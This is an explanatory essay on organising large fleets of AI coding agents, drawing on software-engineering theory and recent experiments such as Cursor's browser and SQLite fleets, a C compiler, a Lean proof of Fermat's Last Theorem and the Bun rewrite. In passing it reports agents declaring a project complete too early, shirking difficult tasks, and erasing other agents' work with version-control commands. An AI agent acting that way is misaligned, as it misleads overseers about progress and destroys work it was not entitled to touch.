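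Distance made no significant difference to how long a change took once Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for the number of people involved, the size of the change and how much of the program it touched. Changes across sites took longer mainly because they involved more people. Staff surveyed reported about two delays a month waiting for information from colleagues, whether those colleagues were near or far, but a local delay lasted 0.9 days on average and a distant one 2.4 days. People also found it harder to work out whom to ask at another site, and heard less useful news in casual conversation. In an earlier case study of a multi-site project, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part was putting the pieces together, largely because this informal contact had broken down.

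### An experiment with 260 configurations of agents

Kim and colleagues, who compared the four team arrangements described at the start, also tried to predict when a team of agents is worth having. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in each of the four arrangements, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations, all with equal computing budgets.

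| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

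Over everything, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. Central teams raised the average score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%.

The best-known result comes from a statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the scores: extra agents tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when it succeeds more often. A plausible explanation is that a good agent leaves a team little room for improvement, while coordination still uses part of the budget.

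The threshold is a shaky rule for choosing between a single agent and a team, though. Peer-to-peer teams gained on the office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and central teams lost 19.2% on the command-line tasks, where it scored 34.4%. The threshold also depends on an estimate of how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score. That estimate was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks.

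The full model explained about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler model, which used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little. The full model was better at ranking, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting scores on a benchmark not used in fitting was much harder.

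Kim and colleagues also report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in central ones. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. For wrong answers, the researchers divided the team's failure rate by the single agent's and got a ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. A planner that checks the workers' results before combining them may well save a lot of wasted effort, but the difference in final results was far smaller than the amplification figures suggest.

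The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. The fitted curve rises roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. This is close to the growth in Brooks's channels, but the curve mixes the effects of team size and arrangement. With three agents, for example, independent teams took 11.4 turns and peer-to-peer teams took 26.1.

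These numbers don't apply directly to the fleets of 2026. The main experiment used at most four agents, and a smaller one went up to nine. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The tasks were also very short, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, whereas the first Fermat run used about six billion. A few messages can use up much of such a small budget, so coordination takes up a larger share of the work than it would in a week-long project, where an hour of planning hardly matters.

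### When running agents in parallel is worth it

Yexiong Lin, Shanshan Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, divide the cost of parallel work into two parts. A single agent learns about a project once and remembers what it decided. Separate workers each have to rebuild that context, by reading the same files and working out the same conventions. Afterwards, someone has to reconcile their results, for instance when two workers have used different names for the same thing. A group of tasks should run in parallel only if

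sum of all the tasks > longest task + rebuilding context + reconciling results

Suppose four tasks need 10,000 tokens each, rebuilding the context takes 6,000 and reconciling the results takes 8,000. One agent would write 40,000 tokens in a row, while a team of four working in parallel would finish in the time it takes to write 24,000. If the tasks needed only 3,000 tokens each, one agent would be faster, at 12,000 tokens to the team's 17,000.

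A planner has to estimate these quantities before the work starts. Lin, Ye and colleagues measure them in tokens because models are poor at predicting how long their work will take. Over 59 tasks, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. Their system, SquidAgent, also tries to reduce both kinds of overhead. Each worker starts with a copy of the planner's history, so it has little context to rebuild, and the planner writes down shared conventions before the workers begin. To leave a margin for error, SquidAgent runs tasks in parallel only when the predicted speedup is at least 1.9 times.

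The researchers compared SquidAgent with seven other systems on nine projects, including games, an online shop and a mathematics textbook. All eight systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. SquidAgent delivered an average of 38.1 words a second, compared with 17.2 for a single agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Only one of the other six systems was faster than the single agent. A Claude model scored the results for quality and gave SquidAgent 98.2% and the single agent 97.1%. Words per second favours long-winded output, but SquidAgent also finished 2.6 times faster on average.

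Each part of the design increased throughput. On four of the projects, the full system produced 42.9 words a second. Throughput fell to 29.1 when the system ran every eligible group in parallel, to 30.9 without copied histories, and to 32.6 without written conventions. One project, a mathematics reference, had six chapters and four appendices that referred to the chapters and to each other. Writing the appendices one after another was faster than writing them in parallel, because fixing the references took more time than working in parallel saved.

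The researchers chose the margin of 1.9 after trying several values on this same project, so the overall result may look slightly better than it would on new projects. Their rule also ignores time spent waiting for tools, such as a slow set of tests. The projects had 6 to 27 files, so the results show that copying context helps a small team but are weak evidence about a thousand agents.

### What agents avoid and what they don't

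Copying a worker along with everything it knows removes most of the time spent on training. In the earlier example, training the five newcomers took a month and occupied five experienced programmers throughout. If the newcomers had been copies that already knew the project, the ten would have finished after 1.2 months instead of 2.2, well ahead of the original two months. Adding agents late is therefore much less risky than adding people late.

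This only works if the harness copies the context, and many don't. In Carlini's compiler project, every new session started as a newcomer and had to learn the project's state from its files. It could do this in minutes rather than weeks, but every session had to repeat the work. Copying has drawbacks too. A history of 100,000 tokens takes up half of the 200,000-token range in which Willison said models often work best, and every copy inherits the planner's mistakes.

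Agents avoid some other problems that human teams have. They don't work in different time zones or leave for another job, and a harness can keep a list of which agent is responsible for what. But large open-source projects may benefit from their size because they are more likely to attract an exceptional programmer. A fleet of identical models can't benefit in this way, although some of its runs will go better than others.

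The remaining costs come from the work itself. Re-dividing a project partway through still wastes unfinished work, and agents still queue for shared files. The delays at Lucent came mostly from the number of people involved in a change, so putting agents on the same network probably doesn't eliminate them. Once copies start working, each learns things the others don't, and they have to exchange messages to stay consistent.

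Agents read those messages faster than people do, but the total reading still grows with the square of the number of agents. Suppose every agent writes a 100-token note each hour and reads everyone else's. In a fleet of ten, each agent reads 900 tokens an hour. In a fleet of 1,000, each reads about 100,000, and the whole fleet reads about 100 million. In a fleet of 10,000, one hour's notes would fill an agent's million-token context, leaving no room for work. If each agent reads only the ten notes that affect its own part, it reads 1,000 tokens an hour at any fleet size, but someone has to identify those ten notes.

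## Dividing the work: interfaces, owners and planners

How many notes an agent has to read depends on how the planner divided the project. Ten notes an hour may be enough if a change to one part rarely affects another, but every agent has to read nearly everything if most changes affect most parts. By the early 1970s, researchers had worked out much of what makes a good division of work for human teams.

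### Parts that rarely affect each other

Many systems consist of parts whose components interact strongly with each other but only weakly with those in other parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls such systems nearly decomposable. Its example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days.

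Each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior. To predict how a room will warm up, for example, you need the average temperature next door but not a reading from every cubicle. If a project has this structure, a worker can go for hours without hearing from the rest of the fleet, and then needs only a short summary of what the others did.

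Simon also compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One has to start the watch again whenever the phone rings. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so a call undoes only a few parts' work. With a 1% chance of a call at each part, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. A full calculation gives about 2,000 times, since the first places some 2.3 million parts per finished watch and the second about 1,170. Agents can lose work in a similar way when a session ends, since the next session can build only on what earlier ones saved.

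### Giving each decision to one owner

Near-decomposability describes a good division but not how a planner can find one. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed a rule for dividing programs, called information hiding. The designer lists the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and gives each to one module, which hides it from all the others. The other modules rely only on that module's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. Parnas thought of a module as a "responsibility assignment", a piece of work with an owner.

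The paper's example is a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, produces every version of each line made by moving words from the front to the back, and sorts the results alphabetically. "Blue whales sing" also yields "whales sing Blue" and "sing Blue whales". Most programmers would divide this program by steps, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and another to run them in order. All of these modules depend on how the computer stores the lines. In the alternative design, one module stores the lines and the others call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word in line five.

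| Decision that changes | Modules affected if divided by steps | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Whether all lines stay in memory | All | 1 |
| How memory packs the characters | All | 1 |
| Whether to store the shifted lines or only an index to them | 3 | 1 |
| Whether to sort everything at once | At least 2 | 1 |

Information hiding also lets work start earlier. When the work is divided by steps, everyone has to agree on detailed storage formats before writing any code. In the bank-statement program, the planner spends the first hour deciding how to store payments while the workers wait. If one worker owned the storage and the others could ask for all payments in March, they would only have to agree on the requests, which the planner might list in ten minutes.

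### Conway's law

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure. If two parts of a system interact, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface, so they must have been in contact. Choosing a team structure therefore rules out designs that would need contact between groups that can't communicate. In one of Conway's examples, a company assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

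Conway recommended organising a project by its need for communication. This need changes with the design, and the first design is almost never the best, so the organisation has to be flexible. A harness can reorganise a fleet of agents far more easily than a company can its staff.

There is stronger evidence that organisation affects quality than a few anecdotes. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) from Windows Vista, which had over 50 million lines of code and had been worked on by several thousand engineers. For each binary, the study calculated eight measures from the change records and Microsoft's staff hierarchy. These included how many engineers had edited the binary, how many of its past editors had left the company, how low in the hierarchy one manager's staff accounted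 for three-quarters of the edits, and how many separate organisations had made more than a tenth of the edits.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were prone to failure in the six months after release. They also built models from more traditional measures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

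| Basis of the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Nagappan and colleagues measured failures, so they didn't test whether the design of Vista copied Microsoft's structure. Difficult binaries may also attract engineers from more departments, so the difficulty could explain both the mixed ownership and the failures. One of the eight organisational measures was the number of edits, which reveals little about structure. Still, ownership predicted failures better than code complexity did. Harnesses that use version control already record which agent changed which file, so similar measures would be easy to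 calculate for a fleet.

### Five designs for a browser fleet

Cursor tried four ways of organising its browser fleet before settling on a fifth. In the first, all agents had equal rank and used a shared file to claim tasks and see what others were doing. Before changing the file, an agent had to obtain a lock, which gave it a temporary exclusive right to do so. Lin found that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or misunderstood what it was for. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's compiler agents also used locks, but each task had its own file, so a lock affected only agents that wanted the same task.

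Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the shared file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but no agent was responsible for any area of the browser. Agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

In the third design, a planner wrote the plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but no round could end until its slowest worker finished, and the fleet couldn't adjust a plan partway through. For the fourth design, Lin combined the planner and executor in one agent that ran continuously. That agent had too many jobs. It did work itself, handed out only a few narrow tasks, and declared the project complete too early.

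The final design was the tree of planners and workers described at the start. The top planner owns the whole goal and writes no code, and each planner below it fully owns one part of the goal. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code. Workers don't communicate with each other, and planners learn about their progress from short reports, so the design assumes that the project is nearly decomposable.

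The fleet also had an integrator at first, an agent that checked and merged every change. Hundreds of workers had to queue for it. At the fleet's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, an integrator would have had 3.6 seconds to handle each one. Lin removed it because workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Requiring perfect code before every commit slowed the fleet in a similar way. A single typo could hold up everyone, and many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin decided to accept some errors. If 2% of 1,000 hourly commits broke something, there would be 20 faults an hour. With each repair taking 15 minutes, about five faults would be open at any time. If each fault stopped the whole fleet for even three minutes, the stoppages would take up the whole hour. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant but gives no figure,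 and suggests having an agent clean up a copy of the code before release.

The fleet wrote over a million lines of code in about a week and needed no human help once it had started. The browser worked, but not well. When Cursor announced it, the automated build was failing and the code came without build instructions. Willison got it running within days. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign. His own site was legible but repeated a quotation mark in the wrong places. Willison was impressed, while Fortune stressed that the system was buggy, incomplete and expensive to run. Lin later called the browser a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

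Some of the problems came from the instructions. Lin told the agents to implement the web's technical specifications without saying which parts mattered most, so they put effort into obscure features. An early version also had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser. In a later run, the agents split one large program into many self-contained packages. They then spent far less time waiting for it to compile, and the fleet's throughput rose severalfold.

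### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026, Lin compared the old fleet with a redesigned one on a task the old one had struggled with. The agents had to build SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet, the original code or its tests. Lin scored the results on a test suite the agents didn't know about, which contained millions of database queries and their correct answers. After four hours, the new fleet scored between 73% and 85%, depending on which models it used, and the old fleet scored between 11% and 77%. The new fleet eventually reached 100% with every combination of models.

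The difference was largest when both fleets ran on the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old fleet | New fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts (clashing changes to the same code) | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |
| Outcome | Lin paused the run | 80% after four hours |

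The old fleet's extra commits were mostly agents undoing or repeating each other's work. Its worst failure was what Lin calls "split-brain" design, where two planners unaware of each other build the same concept in different ways. In the bank-statement program, one planner might count a refund as a negative payment while another counts it as income. Each part would work, but the totals would not match. The old fleet ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Conway's law would predict this duplication when planners don't communicate.

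In the new fleet, planners have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks that code relying on a decision refers to the right document. If two planners' documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them. When workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own when merging. Unlike the browser's integrator, this agent acts only when changes conflict.

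A worker in the new fleet may also break shared code on purpose if the code needs to change, as long as it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment when they look into the error. This is an easy way to get the comment to the agents that need it, since only those whose code depends on the change get the error.

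The new fleet also wrote much less code. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, both fleets eventually passed the whole test suite, but the old fleet's database engine took 64,305 lines and the new fleet's took 9,908.

A perfect score on these tests doesn't make the result a replacement for SQLite. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that the tests don't cover crash recovery or several programs using one database file at the same time. The version Cursor published can't coordinate access between programs and has no command-line tool. Lin changed many things in the fleet at once, so the comparison can't show how much each change helped.

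### Does the gain come from narrower contexts?

Lin suspects that narrow contexts help fleets more than parallel work does. If that is right, a planner with a few workers could beat a lone agent on a medium-sized project even when speed doesn't matter.

The costs of the SQLite runs offer some support. The workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled both roles, but $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5 did the work, and the second fleet also reached 100%. Once a good planner had made the difficult decisions, the remaining pieces were easy enough for a cheap model. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports a similar difference for Fable 5, which cost $20,057 on its own and $2,234 in total with Composer workers, although Lin graded the solo run only informally.

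But the old fleet also separated planning from coding and gave its workers narrow tasks, and it still did much worse. Narrow contexts aren't enough if nobody has settled the decisions that several parts share. SquidAgent, for instance, worked faster when its workers started with a copy of the planner's history. A worker probably does best with everything relevant to its task, which may be a lot of text, and little else.

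A direct test would be to run the same planners and workers one at a time, then compare the result with a parallel run and with a single agent given the same number of tokens. If the sequential run scored as well as the parallel run and better than the single agent, the gain in quality would come from the narrower contexts, and parallel work would only save time.

### A compiler and one indivisible test

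For most of its two weeks, the C compiler project used existing tests to divide the work, so it needed neither planners nor owners. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. By the end, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and their compiler could build Linux for three types of processor.

The agents all got stuck on the same bug when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it amounted to a single test. Carlini got around this with GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. C programs compile file by file, and files from different compilers can be combined if the compilers follow the same conventions. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents'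 compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the harness could narrow down the problem by compiling more of those files with GCC. Finding one bad file among 1,000 by halving takes about ten rounds. Each agent had different files, so they encountered different bugs and could work in parallel again.

Simon had illustrated the value of such feedback with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind search takes 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. GCC gave the same kind of feedback by showing which parts were right before the whole thing worked. It couldn't help with the pairs of files that failed only in combination.

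The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do even with all of GCC's optimisation switched off. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes. Lin had chosen not to block them in the browser project. Strict checks cause less delay in a fleet of 16 because each failure holds up fewer agents.

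### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August experiment in which agents had to divide a project with no manual and no existing tests. Fleets of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers told some fleets only to form teams, told others which teams to form, and put a "CEO" agent in charge of the remaining fleets.

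These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic says the models have poor taste in games, so a single agent might have done no better.

The records of changes show more about how well the agents coordinated. The researchers tracked the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that agents merged. They also measured code sharing, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on files where the agent wrote more itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, while an agent that wrote 10% of every file it touched scores 0.9.

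Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the share they merged fell steeply as fleets grew. In fleets of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and most were left unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a high merge rate and a relatively large amount of shared code.

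A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence that a project is going well. Agents can avoid every conflict by staying out of each other's files and still produce a game whose parts don't belong together.

### What makes a task easy to divide

Tasks divide best when someone has already made the decisions that several parts share. The SQLite agents had a detailed manual and the compiler agents were implementing an established language, but the game agents had to invent their shared rules while building on them. Even a detailed specification can leave important questions open, as the browser agents' work on obscure features showed.

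Workers also need a way to check their own part before the rest is finished. Without one, a mistake shows up only when all the parts are combined, and every agent may then try to fix it. The agents building the compiler first used separate tests, then comparison with GCC. Anyone building something new has no existing program to compare it with and may have to write the tests first.

Finally, getting each part right and making the parts fit together must be enough to make the whole good. This is largely true of a compiler but less true of a game, because eighty working features can still add up to a dull game, and an agent responsible for only one feature can't notice. Searching many programs for security flaws is the easiest case, because the result is a list and an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

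People can create some of these conditions. Carlini turned one test into many, and splitting the browser's code into packages let agents work on it faster. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* recommends using one or a few agents, with close human feedback, while a product's requirements are still changing. Otherwise, a large fleet would quickly build the wrong product. Once people have tried a small version and written down what they want, a planner has definite requirements to divide into tasks.

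## How errors accumulate, and what checking each part changes

Dividing a project well keeps agents from interfering with each other, but it doesn't ensure that each part is correct. If every part must be correct for the project to succeed, a project with enough parts will almost certainly fail, even with very reliable agents, unless something catches the mistakes.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

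Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If a check after each step catches and repairs 99% of the errors, only one step in 100,000 stays wrong, and the chance of success rises to 99%.

| Steps | No check | Check repairs 90% of errors | Check repairs 99% of errors |
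|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 36.8% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to a given level *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. Two agents that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps and the second a task of 693.

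Checking along the way helps far more than checking only at the end. On a task of 10,000 steps, an agent that starts again whenever the final check fails would need about 22,000 attempts on average. If it instead checks its work every 100 steps and redoes only those 100 when a check fails, it needs about 1.1 attempts per block, or roughly 11,000 steps in all. Simon's second watchmaker saved work in the same way, because an interruption cost him only the part he was assembling and not the whole watch.

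These calculations assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, that an agent never notices and fixes its own mistakes, and that every error is fatal. Cursor's browser fleet let errors through and repaired them later, which works as long as repairs keep up with new errors.

### Is the error rate constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the probability of success. Its success rate would reach 90% only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% only on tasks of 52 seconds. Ord described the evidence as merely suggestive and offered the model as a baseline.

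The data came from METR, which tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time. A constant failure rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter. Zhao reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that Ord had by 2026 concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

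Zhao proves that this kind of data can't establish that either, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would succeed on 50% of tasks that take 2.6 hours and 80% of tasks that take 38 minutes, a length 4.1 times shorter, even though its failure rate never changes during a task. The rate could even be rising within each task.

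Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a longer task. Two reasoning models worked on problems whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt that the models had to look things up in. This somewhat supports giving workers short tasks and only the material they need.

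Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to be fully correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models did worse as the researchers put more wrong answers into the record, and deleting the earlier turns reduced this effect.

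Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Agents now mostly run on such models, so the effect is probably weaker in today's fleets. Replacing an agent also removes its wrong answers from view, except any it has already saved in the project's files.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took division to its limit and used a new agent for every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The harness repeated four steps for each move:

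1. It gave several agents the same strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked each for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It counted the remaining replies as votes, and asked for more until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning position on to the next agents.

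Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion steps, so a million-step task has a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

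The lead needed, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*. In this example, a lead of three is enough for a million steps and a lead of four for a billion. Each step needs about *k* replies, so the total number of replies grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. A billion steps would need about 1,333 times as many replies as a million, rather than 1,000 times as many.

Voting is affordable only because the steps are small. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and agents that each plan a long series of moves will rarely produce the same series once they start making mistakes. At 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as giving it one.

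The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. Some steps were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But discarding both long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the agents share, which is a particular risk when they are copies of one model.

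The Towers of Hanoi also has advantages that most tasks lack. The rules already divide it into moves, and the researchers put a complete strategy in every prompt. The next agent can learn all it needs to know about the past from the position of the disks. Because the researchers knew the correct moves, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps before choosing *k*. Correct answers to the same step are also identical, so a program can count the votes, whereas two correct functions for sorting payments might not share a single line.

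Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test how reliably agents carry out a plan, and left for later work whether agents can devise one. Their method doesn't save time, because each move depends on the position after the previous one, so over a million rounds of replies must happen one after another. If a round took two seconds, the puzzle would take 24 days, however many agents were used.

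### Checking 29,511 theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. According to Anthropic, reviewers had been checking an earlier version for two months when a question from one of them exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to close.

In August 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Excluding boilerplate, about 7% of the final proof came from the failed attempts before the agents moved to Prove2Me and its graph of statements.

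Prove2Me checked each proof separately, using only the statements of the theorems it relied on. An agent could therefore prove theorem A from lemma B while another agent was still working on B. If the proof of A had a gap, Lean rejected it. If B was false, nobody could prove it, so A never counted as fully proved. The fleet might waste time on A, but no finished result could depend on a false one. The final proof used 29,511 theorems. If agents had written them without a checker and got 99.9% right, about 30 would have been wrong, and each could have invalidated the theorems that depended on it.

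In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the main risk was wasted effort, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, agents discovered at 10:10 a.m. that a statement was false, corrected it, and had proved the whole branch by 12:54 p.m. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Reviewers' mistakes like this were tolerable because Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma.

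Checking each theorem separately could still miss circular reasoning. If the proof of A assumed B and the proof of B assumed A, each would pass, but neither theorem would be proved. The morning after the run, the team recompiled every proof from source, and the next day it built them all as a single project, which rules out circular reasoning. The build would have failed if any proof had been missing, or if the theorem had relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted everything.

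Proving theorems in isolation made the full proof bulky. About two weeks later, Anthropic asked Claude to assess it. By Claude's count, roughly two in five of the statements inside the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Updating Lean and its main library required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files. Lean guarantees that a proof is correct, but the proof can still be long and hard to read or maintain.

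### A thousand agents with a head start

In November, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first fleet. They used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

The two times aren't directly comparable, because the second fleet was given much more to start from. Martin explains that Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), along with the definitions these statements used and a one-sentence sketch of the route. It also received 47 lemmas proved in the first run. Agents in the first run had to write their own intermediate statements and sometimes got them wrong. In the second, helpers could rely on the milestones from the start, because the first run had shown that the overall route worked. The second fleet also ran on a newer model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came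 from having more agents.

The second run does show that a fleet can manage with a general-purpose database instead of a specialised platform like Prove2Me. Helpers submitted their proofs to a shared main branch, where an automatic grader checked them with Lean, so the lead agent didn't need to judge whether they were correct.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Few programs come with a check as strict as Lean. Bun, a JavaScript tool that agents translated into Rust, had a good substitute in a large set of tests that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the account isn't independent.

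The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Zig programmers must release memory correctly themselves, and mistakes in this had caused many crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Before any translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules with Claude, and agents determined how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of the rules, including one that allowed agents to restructure code the compiler rejected, but not to use raw pointers just to make it compile. Sumner then tried the process on three files.

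At the start of the full run, the agents shared one copy of the code, and within about two minutes some had run version-control commands that hid or erased the others' changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the files among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. For every file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

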